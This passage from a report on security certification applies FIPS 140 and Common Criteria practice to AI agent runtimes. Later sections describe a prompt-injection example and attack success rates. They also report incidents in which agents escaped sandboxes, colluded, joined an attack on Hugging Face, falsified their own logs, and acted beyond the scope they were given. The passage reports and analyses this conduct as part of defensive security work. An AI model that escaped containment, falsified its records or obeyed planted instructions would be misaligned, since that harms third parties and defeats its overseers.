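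The certificate covers version 3.5.9, a later release in the same series, so the delay between that version's release and its certification was shorter. Customers who needed a validated OpenSSL with these algorithms still had to wait the full 19 months.

Many customers are still waiting for products with the validated version of OpenSSL, because each manufacturer has to put that version into its own product, test it and ship an update. Some manufacturers build the library directly into their programs, so a customer who updates OpenSSL on the same computer doesn't update the copy inside those programs. A vendor that wants its own name on the certificate can reuse OpenSSL's validation, but adding another tested operating environment requires a separate submission to the CMVP.

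Hurst notes that browsers had already adopted post-quantum key exchange. Because federal agencies must use validated encryption, they kept older encryption for longer than ordinary web users did. Delay in cases like this weakens security, and that harm has to be weighed against the benefit of catching any flaws through validation.

### The retirement of FIPS 140-2

The FIPS 140-2 certificates became historical on 21 September 2026 (Lawlor gives 22 September). After that, federal buyers had to find a FIPS 140-3 module, and very few of those supported post-quantum algorithms.

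Even in December, only 23 of the 854 records in Hurst's database (under 3%) covered ML-KEM or ML-DSA. Seventeen were for software, and six were for hardware security modules, the dedicated devices that store and use keys. Only 14 of the 23 covered ML-DSA. Eight of those were for software, and the CMVP had issued six of the eight in November. On the day FIPS 140-2 retired, a buyer looking for validated software with post-quantum signatures would have had at most two options.

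The buyer might not have been able to use either. A Java product usually needs a Java library, for example, and some modules come only as part of one vendor's product. Hurst warns that organisations ordered to migrate can end up with "a deadline and no way to meet it".

NIST published FIPS 140-3 in 2019, seven years before the old certificates were retired. After nearly five of those years, the CMVP had validated only 19 modules under the new standard.

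### Automating the tests

NIST has already automated the tests of individual algorithms through the Automated Cryptographic Validation Protocol (ACVP). The laboratory's software sends a NIST server a list of the algorithms, modes and key sizes the module supports, and the server sends back test inputs and checks the results. Only accredited organisations can use the server for formal tests, but vendors can use a free demonstration server to find faulty algorithms before paying for the formal test.

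ACVP works well because each test has a definite right answer. But most of the evidence for a whole module consists of documents, test records and explanations that CMVP staff have to read.

The Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program (ACMVP) is NIST's attempt to extend automation to this evidence. Laboratories would submit it in a structured format, software would check it against the rules, and the laboratories and NIST would exchange comments through the same system. In October 2025, Lawlor described the project as a pilot.

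The automated validation system was still some way from routine use the following spring. According to atsec's *Updates on the Automated Cryptographic Module Validation Program at ICMC 2026*, the programme for an April conference included a talk on how NIST would deploy it. NIST had just finalised a report on the project's status, but only as of September 2024.

Automation could save a lot of time in the comment stage. According to NIST's older fee schedule, some deficient reports are only incomplete or missing documents, while others reveal a security problem in the module. Software could catch a missing document before the laboratory submits the report, which would avoid months of correspondence. The total savings would depend on how many comments concern paperwork, and there seems to be no public count.

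Other parts of the review will probably still need people. A program can check that every version number matches, but it can't easily judge whether the vendor has drawn a sensible boundary or correctly explained why its random numbers are unpredictable. For hardware at Level 2 and above, someone also has to test the physical protection, such as the tamper seals.

### Who is priced out

Small companies have the most trouble with these costs. *How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022) surveyed organisations about the Common Criteria, and 54% of participants agreed that evaluation was too expensive for the benefits it brought, while none strongly disagreed. A database start-up said it had learnt that certification might cost more than $100,000, which it considered too much for a company at its stage.

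The fee isn't much lower for a company with few customers. A $250,000 certification would cost 0.5% of revenue for a product with $50 million in sales, but 25% for one with $1 million. *Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* finds that vendors are more inclined to certify products that have high profit margins and can protect sensitive government networks.

GAO found that a vendor's later evaluations could be faster and cheaper if it had kept its documentation up to date, since it already had most of the documents and knew the procedure. A newcomer has to pay to prepare the documents and learn the procedure before it knows whether the certificate will bring in any sales, and it may run out of money while it waits.

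Small companies can avoid the cost of FIPS 140 validation by using a module that somebody else has validated. For instance, the maker of an agent runtime could use OpenSSL's validated module to encrypt stored credentials. But that module's certificate wouldn't cover the maker's own tool gateway or policy engine, so it would have to pay to have those evaluated, and perhaps pay again after a patch.

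## After the certificate: patches, drift and withdrawal

A certificate applies to one exact version of a product. When the vendor releases a security patch, the operator can either install it and stop running the certified version, or keep the certified version with a known flaw. Patel describes fleets of certified devices in which some have been patched and no longer match the certificate, while others still have the flaw.

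According to NIST's *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last revised December 2026), a patched cryptographic module is not validated, because nobody has tested the new code, though the old version remains validated. NIST still strongly recommends patching, but says each organisation must decide for itself.

NIST also treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as plaintext, so a federal agency that follows this advice and patches promptly has no recognised encryption until the CMVP validates the new version.

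Staying certified can also mean running old code. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) gives the Go programming language as an example. In August 2026, the validated version of its cryptographic module came from Go 1.24, while the version from Go 1.26 was still waiting for validation. Developers who needed a certificate had to use cryptographic code that was two major releases old.

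### How Common Criteria schemes handle a changed product

The Common Criteria process for updating a certified product is called assurance continuity. CCDB's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) requires the vendor to list every change since certification, work out which evaluation documents each change affects, and test the new version. The vendor sends the results to the national scheme in an impact analysis report.

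The scheme then decides whether the changes are minor or major. Minor changes don't require evaluators to repeat their work, so the scheme adds the new version to the existing certificate's listing and publishes a short maintenance report. If the changes are major, a laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing earlier results where it can, and the scheme issues a new certificate.

CCDB notes that a bug fix, such as a security patch, may be a minor or major change because its effects are unpredictable. Even a change to a very small part of the product can undermine much of what the laboratory concluded. A vendor therefore can't promise customers in advance that the certificate will cover a patched version.

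The rules can also be most lenient for products whose original evaluation was least thorough. At EAL1, evaluators don't examine the source code, so changing it doesn't affect the evidence and can count as a minor change.

For most minor changes, the vendor tests its own patch and the scheme reviews the vendor's report, but no laboratory examines the new version. CCDB assumes that schemes have "an appropriate level of trust in the developer". A laboratory has to check a minor change only if the vendor has altered how it develops or delivers the product.

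Maintenance also does not cover attacks that became known after certification. A vendor that wants up-to-date assurance can request a re-assessment, where the original laboratory repeats the vulnerability analysis on the unchanged product. The result could be very different from the original, as it would be for the TPM-Fail chip once the attack code was public.

But a vendor that expects to fail has little reason to request a re-assessment, which may miss the flaw anyway. 808bits cites EUCLEAK, a leak in Infineon's signing code that went unnoticed for 14 years and through roughly 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level.

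Under the 2021 rules, maintenance generally stopped two years after certification. CCDB's *保証継続* (2024), the Japanese translation of a later version of those rules, lets it continue until the original certificate expires, which under most schemes is five years after certification. In that time, a vendor could release many small updates without any laboratory searching for vulnerabilities again. Small changes that add up to a major one still require re-evaluation.

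### How the CMVP handles a changed module

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 CMVP Management Manual* lists twelve kinds of submission, from corrected contact details to a completely new module, and requires all of them to come through an accredited laboratory. Even when a vendor says that a code change doesn't affect security, the laboratory has to verify this, identify the requirements that the change touches and repeat the relevant tests. Any version or configuration that the laboratory skips without good reason comes off the certificate.

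The categories are strict. For example, a vendor adding an operating system to its certificate can't include an unrelated bug fix in the same submission, even one that has nothing to do with security.

The CMVP has an expedited process for updates that respond to a vulnerability in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, or to another security bug. The vendor gets a laboratory to test the patched module and then submits the result.

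Once the CMVP approves the update, it may remove the vulnerable version from the certificate, which in effect revokes that version's validation. An operator who kept running the old version to stay compliant, despite its known flaw, can therefore lose the certification anyway.

### What 25 maintenance updates contained

Janovsky and colleagues looked at how Common Criteria vendors use maintenance when a product has a known flaw. They searched for certified products with a vulnerability that appeared after certification and before a maintenance update, and manually reviewed the 25 updates they found. All 25 included some vulnerability analysis, but the researchers found several of them troubling.

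One vendor apparently left a vulnerable feature in its product, turned off by default, and changed the manual to keep it off. This may be a legitimate way to keep the certificate accurate, because the evaluated configuration excludes the feature. However, it protects only customers who follow the certified instructions, and Patel's experience suggests that many administrators never open them.

Another vendor fixed three flaws in an update three years after certification, although all three were public before the product was certified. The laboratory's search of public sources should have found them, unless it decided that they didn't apply to the evaluated configuration. The vendor may also have given customers the fixes much earlier and been slow to apply for maintenance.

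In several updates, flaws were dismissed as outside the evaluated part of the product. This could easily be true if the boundary was as narrow as the one for Windows 2000. But the reasoning is in the impact analysis report, which only the vendor and the scheme see, so customers can't check it. Janovsky and colleagues recommend publishing these reports and naming every vulnerability that the vendor considered.

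The researchers chose updates that followed a known flaw, and they don't say in how many of them a flaw was dismissed as out of scope. Their review therefore can't show how common these problems are, but it shows that schemes have accepted such updates.

### The 2019 YubiKey flaw

A YubiKey is a small security device that people plug into a computer to log in or sign documents. Its maker, Yubico, sold a separate FIPS series for customers who needed validated encryption. FIPS 140 requires a module to test itself when it powers up. According to Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019), these self-tests left predictable data in the memory meant to hold random numbers. The first operations after power-up used this data, and the device worked normally once the data ran out.

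The danger depended on what the user did first. An RSA key generated at that moment could have up to 80 predictable bits out of at least 2,048, and Yubico did not think this would let an attacker recover the key. ECDSA signatures were much weaker, because up to 80 of the 256 bits in the secret number *k* were fixed. As with TPM-Fail, an attacker who knew something about *k* in several signatures might work out the private key. To impersonate someone on a website, the attacker would also need to get past the connection's encryption and know the user's password. Yubico knew of no actual attacks.

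Yubico's other products did not have the flaw, so customers who chose the certified series got a weaker device than everyone else. FIPS required the self-tests, and the validation process did not catch the mistake. But Yubico could have run the tests and then cleared the memory, so 808bits goes slightly too far when it concludes that the FIPS requirements caused the flaw.

Yubico found the problem in mid-March 2019 and made corrected firmware available on 30 April. From that date, every device it shipped in the series had the new firmware, although the CMVP had not yet validated it. Yubico published its advisory on 13 June, when it estimated that it had replaced or was replacing most of the affected devices.

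According to the advisory, the new version was still undergoing certification and the old versions' certification had been revoked. If both statements were current, no device in the FIPS series had a valid certificate that day.

Yubico put security ahead of certification, but some of its customers may not have been free to do the same. 808bits argues that when contracts require an active certificate, customers are in effect paying the vendor to keep shipping the flawed version.

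### Why the dilemma has sharpened

Operators now face this choice far more often. The French technology site Clubic reported in November 2026, in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, that the number of flaws recorded that year had already passed 100,000. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than it had fixed in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*.

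The share of these flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so if the total has doubled, the number exploited has doubled too. An operator also can't reliably tell in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

Suppose the vendor of a certified product releases a patch every month and the scheme takes three months to approve each one. Even if the scheme eventually approves every patch, an operator who installs only approved versions is always three patches behind, and one who installs every patch immediately never runs a certified version.

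### Certifying the patch process in advance

One solution is to examine the vendor's patching process during the original evaluation, so that later patches need less scrutiny before release. The European Commission's 2024 regulation on EUCC, the union-wide Common Criteria scheme, allows this. The vendor describes how it develops and releases patches and how the product installs them, and the laboratory checks the procedure. What happens after certification depends on the patch:

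- If the patch affects only functions outside the evaluated part of the product, the vendor releases it and tells the certification body. The certificate doesn't change.
- If the patch makes a minor change of a kind agreed in advance, the vendor can release it and send it to the laboratory for review. The certification body then decides whether to update the certificate.
- If the patch fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects, the vendor can release it while the laboratory re-evaluates the product.

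A patch that makes a major change to fix a less serious flaw has to go through the ordinary review.

An international extension to the Common Criteria takes a similar approach. A draft, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection*, sets requirements for the initial product and the manufacturer's processes but does not require testing the patched product. The final version, ISO/IEC (2023), sets specific patch management tasks for evaluators and provides a template for reporting how a patch affects security.

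The European rules deal with the most dangerous version of the dilemma, because a vendor doesn't have to hold back an urgent fix while the laboratory works. But customers must trust the vendor's procedure for code that no laboratory has examined yet, and a good procedure can still produce a bad patch. The laboratories' workload could also be a problem, because if vendors start issuing critical fixes every few weeks, re-evaluations may overlap and the certificate will fall behind again. Since EUCC only fully replaced the national schemes in 2026, there is probably little experience yet of how the rules work when critical fixes are that frequent.

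Patel points out that these newer procedures still tie a certificate to a named version. This doesn't suit products that change daily or weekly. Schemes could instead certify the process that produces each version and test occasional samples, or certify a small core that rarely changes. Patel thinks neither idea is ready, and both would make a certificate mean less than it does now.

In the meantime, Patel advises vendors to design their products so that security patches affect the evaluated functions as little as possible, and to tell customers which kinds of update preserve the evaluated configuration.

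### Drift and configuration attestation

A product can leave its evaluated configuration without being patched. An administrator may enable an outdated encryption option for one old client, or turn on a setting to investigate a fault and forget to turn it off. Patel calls this drift. Each decision may be reasonable at the time, and the certificate doesn't show the change.

There is little good data on how often this happens. 808bits reports, from its author's experience, that most hardware security module installations drift within months. It also quotes a sales engineer who said over 90% of customers who buy FIPS-enabled modules run them with FIPS mode turned off. That figure is second-hand and comes from a single vendor, though it fits Patel's account of certified products in general.

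Patel also suggests, besides the status command that would reveal drift, that schemes publish the evaluated configuration in machine-readable form instead of leaving it in a written supplement. Software could then automatically compare a device's settings with the certified ones.

Configuration attestation combines these two ideas with a digital signature. A running system issues a signed, machine-readable statement of its version and settings, and the signature lets a buyer or auditor check remotely that the statement came from that system and that nobody has altered it.

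Suppose an administrator gives the agent in the sales task a direct route to the mail server while investigating a fault, then forgets to remove it. The agent can now bypass the gateway, so the block on outside email no longer works. If the runtime's attestation includes its network routes, the company's monitoring software could detect the change within minutes.

An attacker who controls a system could make it falsely attest to the certified settings, unless separate hardware measures the software and signs the result. A TPM can do this, but TPM-Fail showed that a TPM's signing key can leak.

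Attestation doesn't resolve the patch dilemma, because a fully patched system would correctly report a version that nobody has certified. Attestation would at least show the operator which systems are affected. Patel is unsure whether purchasers would read the extra information.

### How certificates end

Many certificates expire. Common Criteria schemes move expired certificates to an archive, while the CMVP marks expired FIPS 140 certificates as historical. A federal agency may keep using a historical module if it accepts the risk. A module also becomes historical if it relies on an algorithm that NIST no longer approves, or if it contains another module that has become historical, so one expiry can end the certification of several products.

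Revocation is more serious, because nobody may cite a revoked certificate as evidence of compliance. The CMVP can revoke a certificate after finding a security flaw, false information in the application, or documentation errors that put users at risk.

When someone reports a flaw, NIST, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the laboratory investigate it together. The two government bodies then decide whether to revoke the certificate, add a warning or do nothing. The laboratory that may have missed the flaw therefore helps assess its impact, although the government bodies can report the laboratory to its accreditor.

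The CMVP considers whether a vendor reported a flaw voluntarily, and it may leave the certificate active until the vendor's correction has gone through. This gives vendors a reason to disclose flaws, but a buyer who checks the active list in the meantime could choose a module that the authorities know is faulty.

Under EUCC, the certification body can also suspend a certificate temporarily while the vendor deals with a problem.

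In the Common Criteria, a re-assessment can also end a certificate. CCDB makes the outcome depend on whether the vendor agrees to publish the report:

| Result | Report published | Report kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Product still meets its original level | Certificate extended | No change |
| Product falls short | Certificate stays valid, but the level reached becomes public | Certificate archived |

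A vendor whose product falls short can therefore keep the certificate by disclosing the result. If the vendor doesn't disclose it, buyers see only an archived certificate, which could easily have expired normally.

This makes it hard to know how often flaws end certificates. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 Common Criteria certificates that had been valid for less than a year, too short a time for the vendors to have planned. Only two of the products (about 5%) had a known vulnerability, which is no higher than the rate for certificates in general, so the researchers suspect that vendors withdrew most of the 43 certificates for other reasons. Flaws could have ended more of them than this count suggests, because the vulnerability database misses many flaws and the schemes hadn't published the reasons for withdrawal.

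Janovsky and colleagues want schemes to give a clear reason whenever a certificate ends. They suggest copying the system for website certificates, which lets software check online whether the issuer has revoked one. A similar service for certified products could warn operators automatically, even if the vendor is reluctant to.

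## What can be certified about an agent runtime

A firewall or a cryptographic module processes whatever arrives, and its behaviour changes mainly when someone patches it or alters a setting. An agent runtime contains a program that decides what to try next. If the gateway refuses a request, the agent may rephrase it, look for another tool or write a script that does the same thing, even when no attacker is involved. In its request for information on agent security (Federal Register, 2026), NIST mentioned the risk that models pursue misaligned objectives.

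The customer can also alter the system the laboratory tested without changing the runtime's own code. Switching to another model may require changing only one setting, and each new tool gives the agent another way to affect outside systems. Even with the same model and tools, an agent may respond differently to the same request, so passing a test once is weaker evidence than it would be for a firewall.

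The Common Criteria handles learned components badly because its tests work through a list of claimed items, which a learned component doesn't have. The component's version also changes whenever its weights (the numbers it learned in training) change. Patel finds it unclear what to require of such a component. A runtime vendor can avoid much of this problem by making claims only about the conventional software around the model, provided those claims hold whatever the model does.

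### The reference monitor

The US Air Force had a similar problem in 1972. It wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer and write their own programs on it, and it had to assume that one of them might be hostile. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out an expert panel's solution, the reference monitor. It checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. (This was James P. Anderson, a consultant, not Ross Anderson, the later critic of certification.)

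The mechanism has to meet three conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The system always invokes it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Always invoking the monitor amounts to complete mediation. Any program exempt from the checks becomes part of the security mechanism, so it must also be small and tamper-proof.

A Honeywell system of the time failed because its protection mechanism was much too large to verify. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. The mechanism therefore included the operating system, which had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

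In an agent runtime, the tool gateway and the policy engine act as the reference monitor. But the mechanism also includes the kernel of the host operating system, which usually keeps the agent's code inside its sandbox, and any service that several sandboxes share. A modern general-purpose kernel is far larger than the Honeywell system, so most runtimes would fail the panel's size test. A vendor could put the kernel outside the boundary and assume that it works, but then little would support the isolation claim.

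Anderson thought an easier version was feasible on existing machines. A system that only answered database queries could be secure if its users could not write programs. An agent with a fixed set of tools is limited in roughly the same way. The agent in the sales task is the harder case because it writes and runs its own scripts. A certificate should state which kind of agent it covers.

The 1972 design's list of permissions treats each access separately, so it would allow both steps of the leak in the sales task. A runtime must also track what the session has read, so that it can block outside email after the session reads personal data. That rule can still be exact if the customer has correctly labelled the tables that hold personal data.

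### Claims that a laboratory can test

Some claims about a runtime are precise enough that a single counterexample would refute them:

| Property | Claim | What the laboratory would try |
|---|---|---|
| Complete mediation | No action reaches an outside system except through the gateway | Every other route out of the sandbox, including shared services |
| Isolation | Code in a session can reach only the listed files, addresses and services, and cannot communicate with other sessions | Reading unlisted files, contacting unlisted addresses and passing data between two sessions |
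| Credential scope | Each credential works only for the approved operation, and the agent never sees it | Searching the sandbox for credentials, and reusing one for another operation or after it expires |
| Refusal on failure | If the policy engine stops or gives no answer, the gateway refuses every action | Stopping or overloading the engine in the middle of a request |
| Log integrity | The log records what the runtime actually did, and nobody can alter or delete an entry unnoticed | Altering old entries, and disguising one command as another |
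| Ability to stop | Within a stated time after a stop order, the session starts no new action and its credentials no longer work | Giving the order while several processes are running |

The laboratory can run all of these tests with a script in place of the model, which makes them repeatable and lets the laboratory send forbidden requests in any order. The result also stays relevant when the customer changes the model, because each claim covers every request any model could make.

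Tools that the customer adds are harder to certify because the laboratory can't test a tool that doesn't exist yet. It can test whether the gateway refuses unregistered tools and applies the registered permissions to the others. The certificate doesn't cover whether a tool behaves as described, so a tool described as read-only could still delete files.

Testing refusal on failure requires a way to make the policy engine fail. Laboratories sometimes have to use special builds for this, so Patel recommends that vendors give their products a documented way to trigger such failures. The laboratory could then test the same software that customers buy.

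The claim about stopping also covers only future actions, a limit that a buyer could easily miss. A stop order can prevent the next email, but it can't recall one that the mail server has already sent.

A precise claim can pass every test and still be false. Anderson discussed "tiger teams", groups of experts who tried to break into military computers. Every known team had succeeded, but he argued that if one failed, the system's security would still be unknown. Likewise, a laboratory that finds no way around a gateway can't conclude that none exists unless the gateway is small enough to verify. The table's claims are still worth certifying because everyone can agree on what would count as a failure.

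The approval step is only partly testable. Errico cites research showing that attackers can forge approval prompts, or make a prompt show something other than the action that will follow. A laboratory can check that the approver sees the exact recipient and text that the gateway will send, and that nothing can change them afterwards, but not that the approver reads them. An agent may take hundreds of actions a minute, and people who get that many prompts tend to approve them without looking.

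### Claims that no test can settle

A vendor may also want to claim that its runtime permits only actions that match the user's intent. Errico separates actions that are always forbidden, such as deleting a production database, from actions whose acceptability depends on context. If a user asks an agent to "clean up my test data", deleting records may be right, but the runtime has to determine which records the user meant, and two competent evaluators might disagree.

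If a runtime scores how well each action fits the request, a laboratory could check and certify that the runtime defers every action scoring below a set threshold. The laboratory has no comparable way to establish that the scores are right for requests it has never seen.

A laboratory also cannot certify that an agent will resist every malicious instruction. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which people hid instructions in material that agents were reading. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages. A marketing email contains a hidden instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, and the user then misses the deadline.

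A perfect reference monitor would allow this, because marking messages as read is part of the assistant's job, and a rule against it would also block ordinary use. The certifiable claims can therefore limit what a hijacked agent does, sometimes very effectively, but they can't prevent the hijacking.

### What a clean run of sessions shows

A vendor that can't prove such a claim might offer test results instead, for example 3,000 sessions without a single harmful action. Suppose every session has the same probability *p* of failing, independently of the others. The chance that *n* sessions all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5%:

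(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With a higher failure rate than 3/*n*, a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/*n* a 95% upper bound. For a customer that runs 50,000 sessions a day, the results would be:

| Sessions without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
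|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 15 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05 (one every 20 days) |

The true rate could be much lower, or even zero. But 3,000 clean sessions can't rule out 50 failures a day, which would be far too many if each one leaked a customer table.

The calculation also assumes that the test sessions are independent and resemble the customer's own. If the laboratory runs 30 tasks 100 times each and failures depend mostly on the task, the 3,000 sessions are closer to 30 independent tests, and the bound is closer to 1 in 10 than 1 in 1,000. When the model changes, the old sessions become largely irrelevant and the laboratory has to start the count again.

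Vendors could also run the test repeatedly and submit only the best result. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, each batch of 3,000 sessions has about a 5% chance of having no failures. A vendor that runs 20 batches has a 64% chance of getting at least one such batch. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to run the sessions itself, or the vendor would have to register each batch in advance.

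### Attackers who adapt

The 3/*n* bound is reasonable for accidents, such as an agent misreading an ordinary request. It doesn't apply to attackers, because they choose their inputs. An attacker who finds one message that works will keep sending it, however rare such messages are in the test sample.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes experiments on an agent that used the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on a public test called AgentDojo. The strongest attack already in that test succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then designed new attacks for this model using some of the test's office tasks, and tested them on office tasks they had held out. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked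 in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments.

The model hadn't changed between the two measurements. A certificate based on the older attacks would have given buyers a figure about seven times too low.

Repeating an attack also makes it more likely to succeed. For five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, at least one of 25 attempts would almost certainly succeed, so some cases must have been much more resistant than others. An average success rate doesn't show these differences, which a buyer would want to know about, especially since the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to running a malicious program.

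These results are from an old model, and newer ones resist attacks much better. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model failed at least once.

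Even a 0.5% success rate is high if an attacker can keep trying. An attacker with a constant 0.5% chance per attempt has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 600 attempts, by the same arithmetic that gives the 3/*n* bound. The success rate did stay roughly constant during the contest, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas.

Attackers in the contest saw the agent's conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Because of these advantages, Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks and don't treat them as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. But in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also concealed it, so the agents may have carried out more harmful actions than the success rates suggest.

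The seventeenfold difference between models is a good reason to keep resistance to hijacking out of a runtime's certificate. A customer could lose most of that resistance by switching models without changing the runtime. CAISI also reports that attacks developed against the more resistant models were especially likely to work on the less resistant ones, but not the reverse. A laboratory that tests with a less resistant model may therefore miss attacks that would work on a more resistant one.

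The organisers promised to repeat the contest because fixed tests go out of date quickly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists several later rounds, the last in August 2026.

### Scoring an attacker with AI models

AI also helps attackers exploit the runtime's ordinary code. *ExploitGym*, a test from May 2026, measures how many of 898 known vulnerabilities in real software, including the Linux kernel, AI agents can turn into working attacks. Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, GPT-5.5 on 120 and GPT-5.4 on 54, while every other combination succeeded on fewer than 15, according to results quoted in Willison's *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). These counts understate the models' ability because some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning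 and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

The attack-potential score that Common Criteria laboratories use has no factor for AI assistance, but it is possible to estimate the effect. Suppose a runtime has a flaw in its sandbox, and anyone can download the runtime and study it. The first column below is for a human expert who needs two months and specialised tools. The other two are a cautious and a bolder guess at what current models would change:

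| Factor | Expert without AI | With AI, cautious | With AI, bolder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two months: 7 | One month: 4 | One week: 1 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
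| **Total** | **17** | **11** | **4** |
| **Levels the product can still pass** | **1 to 3** | **1 and 2** | **None** |

The bolder guess assumes that a model anyone can rent counts as standard equipment and can replace the specialised tools. Calling it standard seems fair for one agent, though a laboratory might reasonably score thousands of agents running for days as more expensive equipment.

A vendor could still earn points by keeping the design secret or by offering the runtime only as a hosted service that limits repeated attempts. But as AI reduces the points for time and expertise, more of the score would depend on secrecy. Infineon's secret method for making keys shows the risk of relying on secrecy, and AI models may also be able to work out a design from the finished program.

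GPT-5.5 solved more than twice as many of the *ExploitGym* tasks as GPT-5.4, so a score can become outdated when the next model appears. A claim that a runtime resists attack should therefore specify the attacker and include an expiry date. For example, a claim could read: "In 500 hours, testers using the models on public sale in November 2026, with the manuals but not the source code, could not make the runtime send labelled data to an outside address. This claim expires on 31 May 2027." The six-month period is a guess, but the two to five years that Common Criteria certificates usually last would be far too long.

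Some results age more slowly. If the gateway refuses an unregistered tool today, the same version in the same configuration should still refuse it next year. But the finding that nobody can bypass the gateway needs an expiry date, because it depends on who has tried.

### Isolation failures in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran *ExploitGym* on tens of thousands of agents with some of its usual safeguards turned off. Each agent was supposed to be isolated from the others and from the internet. METR found that about 1,200 of them communicated through an internal service that their sandboxes shared, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in the same service.

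That service was part of the security mechanism by the 1972 panel's standard, because every agent's isolation depended on it. METR says the service's makers hadn't specifically designed it to keep users apart. A laboratory would have left the service out if it drew the boundary around a single sandbox, and it wouldn't have seen agents communicating if it tested them one at a time. METR also found that the agents achieved things together that they couldn't have done alone, partly because some were willing to fail their own tasks to get information for the rest.

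The agents in the incident also worked on ways to falsify their own records, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Some agents had made it look as if they had run a different command. Linking log entries with cryptographic hashes wouldn't catch this, because the entry is already false when the runtime writes it. A component outside the sandbox has to record the command that actually runs. The 7% figure is approximate because METR's researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

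OpenAI's test asked agents to hack, which is far from ordinary office use, and OpenAI reports that the safeguards in its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. But a runtime's maker can't know which model a customer will install or what the customer will ask it to do. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. A certificate for isolation should guarantee no more than those companies can, and should list the escape routes that the laboratory tried.

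Anthropic then searched its own records and found a simpler kind of failure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into the systems of real organisations in six of 141,006 test runs. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so they didn't need to find an unknown flaw in the sandbox.

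A certificate for that sandbox could have been accurate even though the break-ins occurred, because the operators weren't running it in an isolated configuration. Sampling sessions would probably have missed the problem, because at a rate of six in 141,006, a batch of 3,000 sessions has only about a 12% chance of containing at least one break-in. A script that tried to open an outside connection from inside the sandbox could have found the fault at once. This is a strong argument for testing isolation directly wherever the runtime is installed.

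Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth case, from January, that the first search missed because it left out the set of transcripts containing it. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a separate review found no model had broken out of the company's own sandbox, though models had used several misconfigurations.

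Perfect isolation wouldn't have prevented some other incidents, because the agents were deliberately given internet access. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) adds cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on data and on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the cases in the October report minimal.

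An operator could turn part of the intended scope into a testable rule by listing the addresses an agent may contact and having the gateway refuse the rest. That would have kept the agents away from organisations unrelated to their tasks. It wouldn't stop an agent from submitting the wrong form on a website it was allowed to use.

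## Schemes that already certify agent runtimes

AARM, the specification that describes the sales task, has a conformance scheme that comes closest to a certificate for an agent runtime. Herman Errico published AARM in February 2026 while working at Vanta, which sells compliance software. In *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*, Errico (2026) announced on 30 April that the alliance would take it over. The alliance is an industry body that publishes security frameworks and keeps a public registry of companies that report against them. Errico still co-chairs the group responsible for AARM, according to the alliance's *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM) Working Group* page.

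### AARM's nine requirements

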